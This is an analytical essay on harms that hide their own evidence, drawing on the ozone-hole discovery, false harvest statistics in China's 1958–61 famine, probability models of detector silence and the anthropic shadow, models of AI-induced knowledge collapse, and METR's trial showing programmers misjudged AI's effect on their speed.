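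### Confirmation and publication

A few months later, in the Antarctic spring of October 1984, the South Pole station sent its new readings directly to the NASA team, and they agreed with the satellite's. That December the team submitted an abstract on the low ozone values for a conference in Prague the following August.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published first, on 16 May 1985. At the Prague conference, the NASA team showed a satellite map of ozone loss covering the whole continent. *The New York Times* printed one of NASA's maps in November. The South Pole scientists later withdrew their faulty readings for October to December 1983. Their paper, *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985* (Komhyr, Grass and Leonard, 1986), reported that ozone there had fallen by roughly 20 per cent since the mid-1960s.

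NASA's software had kept the low readings and marked them as doubtful. In a popular version of these events, the software threw them out automatically, and nobody at NASA knew about them until the British article appeared. Statistics teachers still often use this version as a warning about discarding unusual data. McPeters blamed it on a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing the ozone data, and who gave an incorrect answer when an interviewer for the television programme *NOVA* asked him why NASA had not found the hole first.

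Joseph Farman, the senior British author, said in an oral history interview that the software had flagged something like 70 per cent of the October data and that nobody was looking at it. Bhartia and McPeters, who say that the team found the anomaly within hours, are describing their own group's work and have an interest in defending it. The abstract of December 1984 is better evidence than either side's memory. It supports Bhartia and McPeters, because the team submitted it five months before the British article appeared.

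The software did set aside genuine readings, as the popular version says. To recover them, the team had to extrapolate new profiles with less ozone from those for 200 and 250 units. Later measurements showed that the new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, although the errors in the resulting maps were not large.

It is hard to say how much the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to limit CFCs, depended on the British team's discovery. UKRI cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later without it. Schmidt argues that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have found the hole soon enough to have a similar effect on the negotiations. Schmidt's view is more plausible, since NASA had already arranged to present its results three months after the British published theirs. Governments had also begun planning to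 phase out CFCs before anyone announced the hole.

### Settling the cause

The loss had been confirmed, but its cause was still uncertain. Farman and his colleagues blamed chlorine from CFCs, but there were two other serious explanations. Air naturally low in ozone might have been rising into the stratosphere from below, or the change might have followed the sun's regular cycle of activity. Shanklin thought Halley's record should have ruled out the solar explanation immediately, because it covered more than one cycle. The satellite scientists had a shorter record, which could not rule it out.

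By 1987 the spring loss exceeded 50 per cent of the total ozone overhead. Between 15 and 20 kilometres up it reached 95 per cent in places, according to *Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter of an international scientific assessment. None of the chemical models had predicted a change of this size. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues had proposed that reactions on polar clouds could explain the loss.

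NASA tested the competing theories in 1987 by flying research aircraft into the hole. Their instruments found high concentrations of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, in the air that was losing ozone. Rising air or a change in the sun would not have produced that result. Schmidt calls the campaign's evidence for the chlorine explanation definitive.

### Why the errors did not last

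Ozone loss interfered with its own detection in one respect. A moderate decline would have stayed within the range that NASA's software accepted, but the severe decline pushed readings below it, so the software marked the worst losses as doubtful. However, the number of flagged readings rose with the loss, and that rise alerted the team. If the software had silently replaced every low value with 180, the harm would have been much closer to self-concealing.

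The other problems were unrelated to ozone and to each other. Contaminants dirtied the satellite's optics, slow computers delayed its data, someone at the South Pole used the wrong wavelengths, and the British did not send their readings to the archive. A mistake in one record was therefore unlikely to recur in another, and an independent instrument could expose it. In the lead laboratories, by contrast, a second measurement often repeated the error of the first.

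The ozone scientists also had two advantages that investigators of other harms may lack. They had a baseline from before the damage, largely because Britain had started measuring ozone at Halley in the 1950s for unrelated reasons. The loss was also concentrated in one region and one season, so they could compare ozone levels there with those in other regions and seasons.

### The coming gap in measurement

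Satellites now measure much more than the thickness of the ozone layer, but some of these measurements may soon end. *The Imminent Data Desert* (Salawitch, Smith and colleagues, 2025) warns about the loss of two ageing satellites, NASA's Aura and Canada's SCISAT-1. Other instruments will continue to measure ozone and fine airborne particles, but measurements of water vapour in the stratosphere will become sparse. Near-global measurements will end for chlorine compounds and for *tracers*, gases such as nitrous oxide that show how air is moving. Scientists would therefore still see a loss of ozone but would find it harder to establish the cause.

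Ozone over the southern middle latitudes fell in the months after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20. Measurements from the two satellites showed that hydrogen chloride had become scarcer, while more reactive forms of chlorine had increased by more than standard models could explain. Researchers proposed that hydrogen chloride had dissolved in the smoke particles and reacted there. They used measurements of nitrous oxide to help estimate how much of the ozone loss came from changes in air movement instead. Researchers now think that both the chemistry and the air movement contributed. Salawitch and colleagues say that without such measurements, it would be impossible to determine the causes of a similar loss from observations.

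Ozone over the northern middle latitudes has not measurably recovered since 1996, although CFCs have been declining, and the reason is still unexplained. Shifts in air circulation may be responsible, as may rising levels of other chlorine compounds that the Montreal Protocol does not cover. Weather can also obscure the trend. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and said that recovery was still on track.

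Salawitch and colleagues expected Aura to shut down by the middle of 2026, but it is still working. In December 2025 NASA was planning to retire Aura and its sister satellites, Terra and Aqua, possibly as early as the end of 2026. Two months later it asked companies and universities whether they would help run them. According to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks commercial partners for Terra, Aqua, Aura Earth science satellite operations* (2026), only two of Aura's four instruments still operate, and the three missions share staff and infrastructure. Terra's scientific work ended on 1 December 2026.

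In a September 2026 update, NASA said Aura and its remaining instruments were in good or excellent health. The agency cautiously expects the solar panels to supply enough power until mid-2028, and perhaps longer if controllers turn the satellite towards the sun each day. This power forecast does not guarantee funding.

In February 2026 NASA selected a satellite mission, STRIVE, to measure temperature, ozone and particles in the stratosphere over most of the globe. It still has to pass a review in 2027. Neither STRIVE nor a Canadian mission that should improve the measurement of water vapour will launch before 2030. If Aura stops in mid-2028, at least a year and a half will pass before either can take measurements, and scientists studying a disturbance that starts in the meantime may have no recent baseline for comparison.

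## Famine and false statistics in China, 1958 to 1961

Between 1958 and 1961 a famine killed tens of millions of people in China, most of them peasants. The political campaign that did much to cause it also silenced the officials and citizens who could have reported it. *Famine in China, 1958-61* (Ashton, Hill and colleagues, 1984) calls it the largest famine in human history and says that the outside world hardly noticed.

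### How officials came to report impossible harvests

In November 1957 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, announced that China would overtake Britain's industry within fifteen years. The campaign that followed, the Great Leap Forward, put peasants into large communes and set high targets for grain and steel. About 41 million workers left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), Mao forced two senior colleagues who wanted slower growth to confess their mistakes, and the party removed cautious provincial leaders while he promoted enthusiasts.

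Local officials began competing to report record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest equal to about 15 tonnes a hectare. Claims for rice rose from about 25 tonnes a hectare in July to about 450 in September. Fan and colleagues give figures for 22 provinces, all of which exaggerated their 1958 harvests. Jilin, the most accurate, overstated its harvest by 13 per cent, and Shandong reported about four times what it had grown.

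Leaders in Beijing knew that some of these claims were false and tried to correct for them. That November the vice premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration and estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. The true figure was about 200 million. He couldn't correct the claims accurately without knowing how exaggerated they were, and the people who knew had good reason not to tell him.

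The statistical service could not give Beijing reliable harvest figures. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices of its own, so it relied on local bureaux that answered to the officials whose harvests they measured. Its director advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them. A purge of supposed "rightists" in 1957 had also left fewer statisticians and demographers to forecast the 1959 harvest. The state had closed private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and its newspapers were celebrating "sputniks", the name given to claimed record harvests.

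### How false figures deepened the famine

Each autumn the state took grain from the communes to feed the cities, to export and to store, a process called procurement. Peasants had to live on what remained, and they could not legally keep private stores or move to places with more food.

False harvest figures made grain seem so plentiful that Mao proposed planting less of it. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Output fell by 15 per cent that year, yet procurement rose, and net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. In *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a review of a collection of party documents, Bernstein (2013) reports that the state seized 39.7 per cent of the crop in the 1959–60 season and kept 28 per cent after selling some back to the countryside.

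Officials who had exaggerated their harvests now had to deliver grain that did not exist, so they searched for grain that peasants might be hiding. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, investigators later found that county leaders had tortured local officials to make them search harder, and that those officials had then tortured villagers. An official who admitted to a shortage would also have exposed his earlier lie. The famine was a self-concealing harm to this extent, because officials had more to hide as the hunger grew worse.

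### Procurement and regional mortality

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, estimated how many of the deaths the procurement system caused. Their main data cover 19 provinces with 77 per cent of China's population. They calculate that the 1959 harvest left rural people there with an average of 2,329 calories a day after procurement, and that people needed about 804 to stay alive. Equal distribution of this food would have prevented mass starvation, so some places must have had far less than the average.

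During the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, though in normal years the two had no clear relation. Meng and colleagues attribute this to quotas that the government set in advance from past harvests. They illustrate it with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tonnes of food. Region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests are a fifth smaller. To share the expected harvest equally, planners take 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year. In a bad year A grows 200 tonnes and keeps only 94, while B grows 136 and keeps 107. People in A, the more productive region, go hungry even though the country has enough food for everyone.

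To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues calculated a "production gap" for each province and year, the harvest planners would have expected minus the likely actual harvest. Death rates rose with the gap. They compared predicted deaths with the deaths they would expect if every gap had been zero, and concluded that inflexible procurement accounted for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths.

Harvest figures from the Great Leap were unreliable, so "The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" estimates harvests from weather, land area, rural population and the suitability of the land for grain. It also uses a 1990 census sample to count survivors by birth year in 511 counties. Counties with good growing conditions had fewer survivors born in the famine years than their size would suggest. These counts support the regional pattern without relying on official reports from 1959,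 although they miss deaths among the elderly. The paper's estimate that inflexible grain procurement accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths is much less certain. It depends on a reconstruction of what planners expected, and it cannot separate the effect of taking too much grain from that of returning it too late.

Meng and colleagues say that planners often based grain quotas on harvest figures at least two years old. Quotas would therefore have been too high after any sudden fall in output, even if no one had lied, and exaggerated reports would have made them higher still. Fan and colleagues give false reports a larger role, because the system had adjusted to bad harvests before. After floods in 1954, the state reduced procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain there. Between 1954 and 1962, provinces whose output fell generally had to deliver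 less, except in 1959 and 1960. This is a good objection to blaming rigid rules alone, but it does not prove that Beijing did not know how poor the harvests were, because 1959 and 1960 were also the years when asking for a lower quota was most dangerous.

### What the leaders knew

Some accurate reports did reach Beijing. In April 1958 the party's central office circulated a summary describing acute food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. That October Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan. According to The Concord Review's *great famine* (2025), he received a table in April 1959 showing 25.17 million people without food in fifteen provinces. He told the provincial leaders to deal with the shortages promptly, but he thought the crisis would last two months and did not relax food policy. Reassuring reports soon followed, including one that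 Henan and Hebei had stopped the hunger from spreading.

Honest reporting became much more dangerous after July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap at a party meeting in Lushan. Meng and colleagues describe him as the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, though Fan and colleagues say his letter to Mao attacked false harvest reports without mentioning famine. Mao purged him and began a new campaign against rightists. In 1961 it emerged that 70 per cent of 3.65 million officials had been wrongly labelled as rightists in that campaign.

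Local leaders also stopped citizens from informing Beijing. A county party secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. One was a propaganda official's letter to Mao about false harvests and mass starvation, and his superiors sent him to hard labour. In Shizhu some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints.

In October 1960 Mao received a report that hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan. He ordered investigations, and in 1961 the government cut grain procurement and imported 5.81 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from about ten million in 1960 to two million in 1961, even though the countryside kept less grain per person. This suggests that earlier relief could have saved millions of people.

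Fan and colleagues argue that provincial officials knew how severe the famine was but Beijing did not until late 1960. They infer this from grain movements. By 1959 provincial officials were selling more grain back to the countryside where the famine was worse, but central transfers did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. However, central leaders who knew about the famine and refused to help would have produced the same transfers.

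Bernstein (2006), in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, puts more weight on Mao's refusal to heed evidence of starvation. Mao had acknowledged in late 1958 that pressure on officials was leading to starvation, yet he revived the same policies after Lushan. He expressed concern about deaths again in spring 1960 but did not press hard enough to stop them. More notoriously, he said in March 1959 that it was better to "let half the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. South China Morning Post's *A calamity made by man* treats this remark as proof that he knew of mass starvation and condoned it. Bernstein regards it as hyperbole, partly because Mao showed concern about far smaller numbers of deaths, but thinks it may have encouraged subordinates to be ruthless.

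Leaders in Beijing may well have underestimated the deaths of the following winter. But Mao was partly responsible for his own ignorance, because by then he had received enough warnings to justify an investigation, and his campaign had punished the people best able to conduct one.

### Sen's argument about the press and elections

The economist Amartya Sen argues that democracies with a free press do not have famines. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003) recounts that Sen did not consider democracy in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), but that reports about China led him to the idea soon afterwards. A free press informs the government and the public about hunger, while elections and opposition parties pressure the government to act. Sen thinks famines are easy to prevent once a government makes a serious effort. He contrasts China with India, which had its last substantial famine in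 1943, four years before independence.

The two parts of his argument apply to different stages of the Chinese famine. In early 1959 Beijing had alarming information, but no voters or opposition parties could punish it for failing to act. After Lushan it also lost much of the information. A free press without elections might have solved only the loss of information.

Sen's critics have looked for famines under democratic governments. Myhrvold-Hanssen's *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) cites the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discusses Zimbabwe, where the government harassed journalists but newspapers would still have reported a famine, and voters could in principle remove the president. Whether such cases refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine and how much freedom makes a democracy. No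 evidence could count against his claim if his defenders decide afterwards that any country with a famine was not a proper democracy.

Even if Sen is right about famine, chronic hunger can persist in a democracy, since it is less sudden and makes less striking news. Comparing India with China also cannot isolate the effect of a free press, because China had abolished private grain markets. Meng and colleagues note that economies without such markets suffered over 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths. The governments of these economies generally suppressed criticism too, so it is hard to separate the effects of censorship from those of central planning.

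### Counting the dead

Evidence of the famine reached the outside world long before any reliable count. Miriam and Ivan London interviewed Chinese refugees in Hong Kong from 1965 to 1975 and published what they learned, but the mainstream press mostly ignored them, according to the Carnegie Council.

The count became possible when China released detailed census and survey data in the early 1980s. China held censuses in 1953, 1964 and 1982, and in 1982 it also surveyed more than 300,000 women about their marriages and births. *Marriage and Fertility in China* (1985) describes how researchers used the answers to reconstruct birth rates back to 1940.

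*Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982* (Hill, 1988) uses these sources to reveal unrecorded deaths. Hill applied the survey's birth rates, with some corrections, to the number of women alive each year, and calculated 270.7 million births between the 1953 and 1964 censuses. If nobody had died, these births would have raised the population from 582.6 million in 1953 to 853.3 million in 1964, but his adjusted total for 1964 was only 696.4 million. Hill assumed that migration was negligible, so about 156.9 million people must have died, of whom the authorities had registered only 94.6 million.

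The ages of survivors help date the deaths of children. Only 69 per cent of boys born in the year from mid-1958 were alive in 1964, compared with 81 per cent of those born a year earlier. Adult deaths have to be dated from registrations, which rose from 7.2 million in the year ending mid-1958 to 13.9 million in the year ending mid-1960. China published the underlying rates in 1983. If officials recorded them at the time, the state had evidence of the disaster in its registers while its harvest reports concealed it.

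Hill puts the toll at about 30 million premature deaths and 33 million lost or postponed births. Meng and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 16.5 million deaths, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. The estimates differ partly because researchers make different allowances for unregistered deaths and different assumptions about how many people would have died anyway.

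Estimates of the famine's death toll depend heavily on the baseline used for normal mortality. Hill's figures imply about 70 million deaths from all causes in the four years from mid-1958. The famine killed about 21 million people if 12.2 million deaths a year were normal, as in the year before, and about 30 million if 10.1 million were normal, as in the year after. Neither year is an ideal guide, because mortality had been falling before the famine, and the famine had already killed many frail people who would otherwise have died soon after it.

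The concealment delayed relief until millions had died, but it was temporary because survivors could still report their ages and the births of their children. Lead had contaminated the measurements themselves, and ozone loss had surprised scientists who expected little change. In China, by contrast, many people could see the famine, and the government punished them for reporting it.

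## Models of harm, detection and silence

After July 1959, honest reports of hunger became rarer in China even though the famine was getting worse. A simple model can show when a growing harm makes honest reports of it rarer. The numbers in the model and in the examples of silence and shared failure that follow are invented for illustration.

### When fewer reports mean more harm

Let H be the number of cases of some harm. Suppose that people detect and report a share of them equal to 0.5 × e^(−0.02H). This share is about half when H is very small, and it shrinks by about 2 per cent with each extra case. The number of reports is H times the share. In the last column of the table, an independent instrument keeps the share from falling below a tenth.

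| Cases (H) | Share detected | Reports | Reports if the share never falls below 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 41% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 18% | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 7% | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| 150 | 2.5% | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without the instrument, reports peak at about 9.2 when there are 50 cases. They then fall to 3.7 at 150 cases, fewer than the 4.1 at 10 cases. Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell a small harm from a large one, because 4.1 reports could mean 10 cases or about 143. If reports fell from 9 to 4, that person might conclude the problem was going away.

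Reports fall only if the share of cases detected shrinks proportionally faster than the harm grows. When cases double from 50 to 100, the share detected drops by almost two-thirds, so reports decline. If the share had only halved, reports would have stayed level. An exponential decline always becomes steep enough eventually, but the exponential form is an assumption, and a real harm might weaken detection more gradually.

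In the last column, the share is 0.1 + 0.4 × e^(−0.02H), and reports keep rising. Even a minimum share of 6 per cent would prevent the fall in reports. An independent instrument can therefore miss most cases and still correctly show that a harm is growing.

Reports also fall when a harm really declines. To distinguish this from a drop in detection, an investigator has to separately measure the share of cases detected, for instance by searching a small area thoroughly and checking how many of the cases there were already known.

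### What to conclude from silence

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a harm is present, and that her detectors raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it is absent. In 1,000 such situations, the harm is present in 300 and absent in 700. The detectors stay silent in 630 of the 700.

If they catch 90 per cent of harms, they miss 30 of the 300 harmful situations and stay silent 660 times in all, so the chance of harm after silence is 30 in 660, or about 4.5 per cent. If they catch only 20 per cent, they miss 240 and stay silent 870 times, so the chance is 240 in 870, or about 28 per cent.

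Silence from good detectors is reassuring, but silence from weak ones barely changes the investigator's estimate of the probability of harm. If the weak detectors caught 10 per cent of harms, the same as their false alarm rate, silence would leave her estimate unchanged at 30 per cent. Even if they never caught a harm, silence would raise it only to 32 per cent. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a woman who fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. If she catches no small fish, she learns little or nothing about how many there are, and she has no reason to think the pond is full of them.

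Damage to the detectors can itself be evidence of harm. Suppose detectors weaken in 60 per cent of situations where the harm is present and 40 per cent where it is absent, since newspapers, for example, also close for unrelated reasons. An investigator who discovers that they have weakened should raise her estimate of the chance of harm from 30 to 39 per cent. If the weakened detectors then stay silent, she should lower it to 36 per cent. She is right to be more worried than she was at first, because the damage raised her estimate more than the silence lowered it.

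### When the hypothesis cannot be falsified

If an alarm would count in favour of a self-concealing harm, the laws of probability require silence to count at least slightly against it. With the weak detectors, an alarm would raise the chance of harm from 30 to 46 per cent, and silence would lower it to 28 per cent. Alarms occur 13 per cent of the time and silence 87 per cent, and the average of 46 and 28 per cent, weighted by those frequencies, is the original 30. The weighted average equals the original chance whatever the numbers. Critics can object that nobody could ever disprove such a harm, because its supporters would take an alarm as proof of the harm and silence as proof of the concealment, but supporters cannot consistently do both.

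Supporters of the hypothesis can make it testable by estimating the detection rate in advance. They can do this by planting known errors and counting how many the detectors catch. If the rate is 90 per cent, silence would be strong evidence against the harm, reducing its probability from 30 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

The objection succeeds against anyone who lowers their estimate of the detection rate only after no harm has been detected. If a survey finds nothing and a supporter then decides that the harm must have corrupted it, no survey could have changed their mind. The objection also succeeds if the harm supposedly disables every possible detector, because the hypothesis then predicts nothing observable.

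### Detectors that fail together

Suppose a society has four detectors, each of which misses a harm 20 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all four miss it 0.2⁴ = 0.16 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a quarter of each detector's misses have a single cause that disables all four at once. That cause alone makes all four miss the harm 5 per cent of the time. Separate failures that happen to coincide add only about 0.06 percentage points, so all four now miss the harm about 5 per cent of the time, more than 30 times as often as before.

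Adding more detectors with the same weakness barely helps, since ten of them would still all miss at least 5 per cent of the time. Replacing one of the four with a detector that also misses 20 per cent of harms, but for unrelated reasons, works better and lowers the chance that all four miss to about 1.1 per cent. The ozone instruments had this advantage because each went wrong in a different way.

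Someone who wrongly assumes the detectors are independent will also find their silence too reassuring. Suppose the prior chance of harm is again 30 per cent and the four detectors as a group raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. Silence from all four then reduces the chance of harm to less than 0.1 per cent if they are independent, but only to about 2.4 per cent with the shared cause.

AI could be such a shared cause. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that a few language models could come to control which knowledge spreads. People may not notice that they depend on the same model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article based on it himself. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, although its substance came from the model. Ten articles written this way could look like ten independent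 opinions. The paper acknowledges that writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

### The anthropic shadow

In the extreme case, a harm removes everyone who could have detected it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) examines how this affects estimates of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. People study these risks by counting past events, but they could never find one that would have prevented their own existence. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of history that nobody could observe for this reason.

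Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. For people alive afterwards, the chance that their past contains the catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). In the paper's example, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 200 such planets, catastrophe would strike 100 and leave survivors on 10, so 110 would still have inhabitants. Only 10 of those 110, or one in eleven, would have a catastrophe in their past, although the true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

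In general, the true chance is (1 − P + PQ) / Q times the survivors' estimate. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

Researchers look for records that a catastrophe would have left intact. The Moon preserves craters much better than the Earth does, but in 2010 scientists could not date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones came from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. Astronomers can avoid much of the problem by searching for dangerous asteroids directly.

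Thomas argues that the shadow does not bias the estimates. He agrees that, for any given rate of catastrophe, survivors will tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than that rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out.

For example, suppose the inhabitants of a planet look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, and each eruption had a 10 per cent chance of leaving survivors. If the eruption rate were one in two per period, they would have had only about a 1 in 700 chance of surviving that long. If it were one in eleven, the chance would have been about 39 per cent. Taken together, their survival and the single eruption favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. They should not multiply the observed frequency by 5.5 to correct for survival. That factor applies only if they already know that the rate is one in two, in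 which case survivors should expect to find one eruption in 11 periods instead of 5.5.

Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but today it stays quiet. The dog's silence suggests that there were few heads, but once the man has counted the results, it adds no evidence about the coin.

One objection is that the man could have heard a bark, whereas nobody can discover their own extinction. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. She knows about the same eruptions as people on Earth and knows that they survived. Since she has the same evidence, she should reach the same estimate, even though only she could have discovered a fatal eruption. This reply is convincing, although some writers still defend the shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the shadow but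 estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100.

Even if Thomas is right, studying only survivors can be misleading if the investigator chose them because they survived. In another of his examples, a man seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is little evidence about the diet, because he would have found centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten young people at random and they had all lived to 100, that would have been good evidence. Judging the health of journalism by visiting only the newspapers still in business would be the same mistake.

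### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

A society can also lose knowledge while all its members survive. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of the information they think worth seeking. In one of the paper's examples, repeated by The Decoder, a user asks a language model what causes inflation and it answers "monetary policy". The answer leaves out other schools of economic thought, though it is not fabricated.

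Peterson simulates 25 people trying to learn about the world. He represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, a person can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. In the default version, the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they use past results to judge which source is worth paying for.

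Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the existing public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know and searches within that narrower range. Peterson suggests that its members might assume earlier people would have kept any valuable rare idea. They would be wrong to infer this from the absence of such ideas, because cheap AI samples had made earlier people less likely to look for them.

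In the model, the gap between public knowledge and the truth can range from 0 to 1. After nine generations it is 0.09 if AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 if they are half price. The exact values mean little outside the model, since the curve is only a metaphor for knowledge.

The simulation also shows how people could avoid collapse. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails once and then stays stable. The damage is small if the AI covers ideas up to two standard deviations from the centre. People who learn quickly that rare ideas have become valuable will pay more to find them, which offsets much of the discount's effect. In a simulation by Collins and colleagues, which *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes, people can learn for themselves or copy an AI system that learns from the population.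 Easy copying brings no lasting benefit to the population unless people can override the AI and learn afresh when a copied answer fails.

### How better advice could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people's incentive to learn. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and adds a little to what all doctors know, but she ignores this wider benefit when deciding whether to do the work.

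General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so it needs constant renewal. The model measures the stock of it, X, as a precision, which is the inverse of uncertainty. The next period's stock, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + cE) + d

where E is everyone's total effort, c is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and d is the uncertainty that change adds.

Now an AI system gives the doctor advice about her patient. Because she already has a good answer, she makes less effort. This is sensible for her, but she adds less to the general knowledge that doctors share. The next doctors inherit less of that knowledge, which makes their own effort less useful to them, so they make even less.

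Whether this process ends in collapse depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4. If the stock of general knowledge halves when very little is left, maintaining it takes only a quarter as much effort as before. If the elasticity is 2, people only halve their effort, so the stock recovers. If it is 6, they cut it to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

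If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which falls as the AI becomes more accurate. If it is above 4, general knowledge can settle at a high level or vanish, depending on how much there was at the start. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy general knowledge vanishes whatever the starting amount. People's welfare is therefore highest when the AI is only moderately accurate, and the paper considers rules that would make the AI's advice less precise.

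The model also suggests how the loss could go unnoticed. Below an elasticity of 4, people know more and more about their own cases as the AI improves, even while general knowledge declines. Above 4, the same can happen until the AI's accuracy approaches the point of collapse. Users who judged the AI by how well it informed them about their own cases would have little warning. This inference goes beyond the model, because the people in it know how much general knowledge remains.

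Acemoglu and colleagues identify several conditions that weaken or prevent the collapse. Professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, can make effort less elastic. If people can add to general knowledge without much extra effort on particular cases, the critical elasticity rises above 4. Better sharing of what people learn always helps, and the result may not hold if AI improves that sharing fast enough. But a companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), finds that the form of sharing matters. In that model, AI systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

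The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge of its own, but AI systems have already predicted protein structures and proved theorems that anyone can use. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a fixed amount of AI-generated knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that general knowledge could increase if AI's own contribution grows as it becomes more accurate, or if AI helps a doctor turn a hard case into a published report.

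Their most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. They expect it to vary widely, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable, while people in other fields may have little reason to make an effort once AI answers their questions. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want, and argues that including them would change its results. The same issue matters for Peterson's simulation, because its young people learn only from the public record and have no elders to tell them what it omits.

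The model makes predictions that can be tested. Kallel and El Louadi point out that AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. Public sharing should fall first, and there is some evidence that it has. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites, where some of the knowledge would still exist but researchers could not count it.

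## Experiments on whether people notice that AI has misled them

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people always know how much general knowledge remains, but real people may not even know how AI has affected their own work. Experimenters can measure the effect with a clock, an answer key or another independent instrument, and compare it with what people believe about themselves.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

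The best-known result comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent.

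The programmers had themselves reported the working times that contradicted their estimates. But each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they could not compare the two times for the same task. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted that AI would save 39 per cent of the time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38 per cent.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. The slowdown reflects the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date, so the more lasting finding is that the programmers misjudged their own speed.

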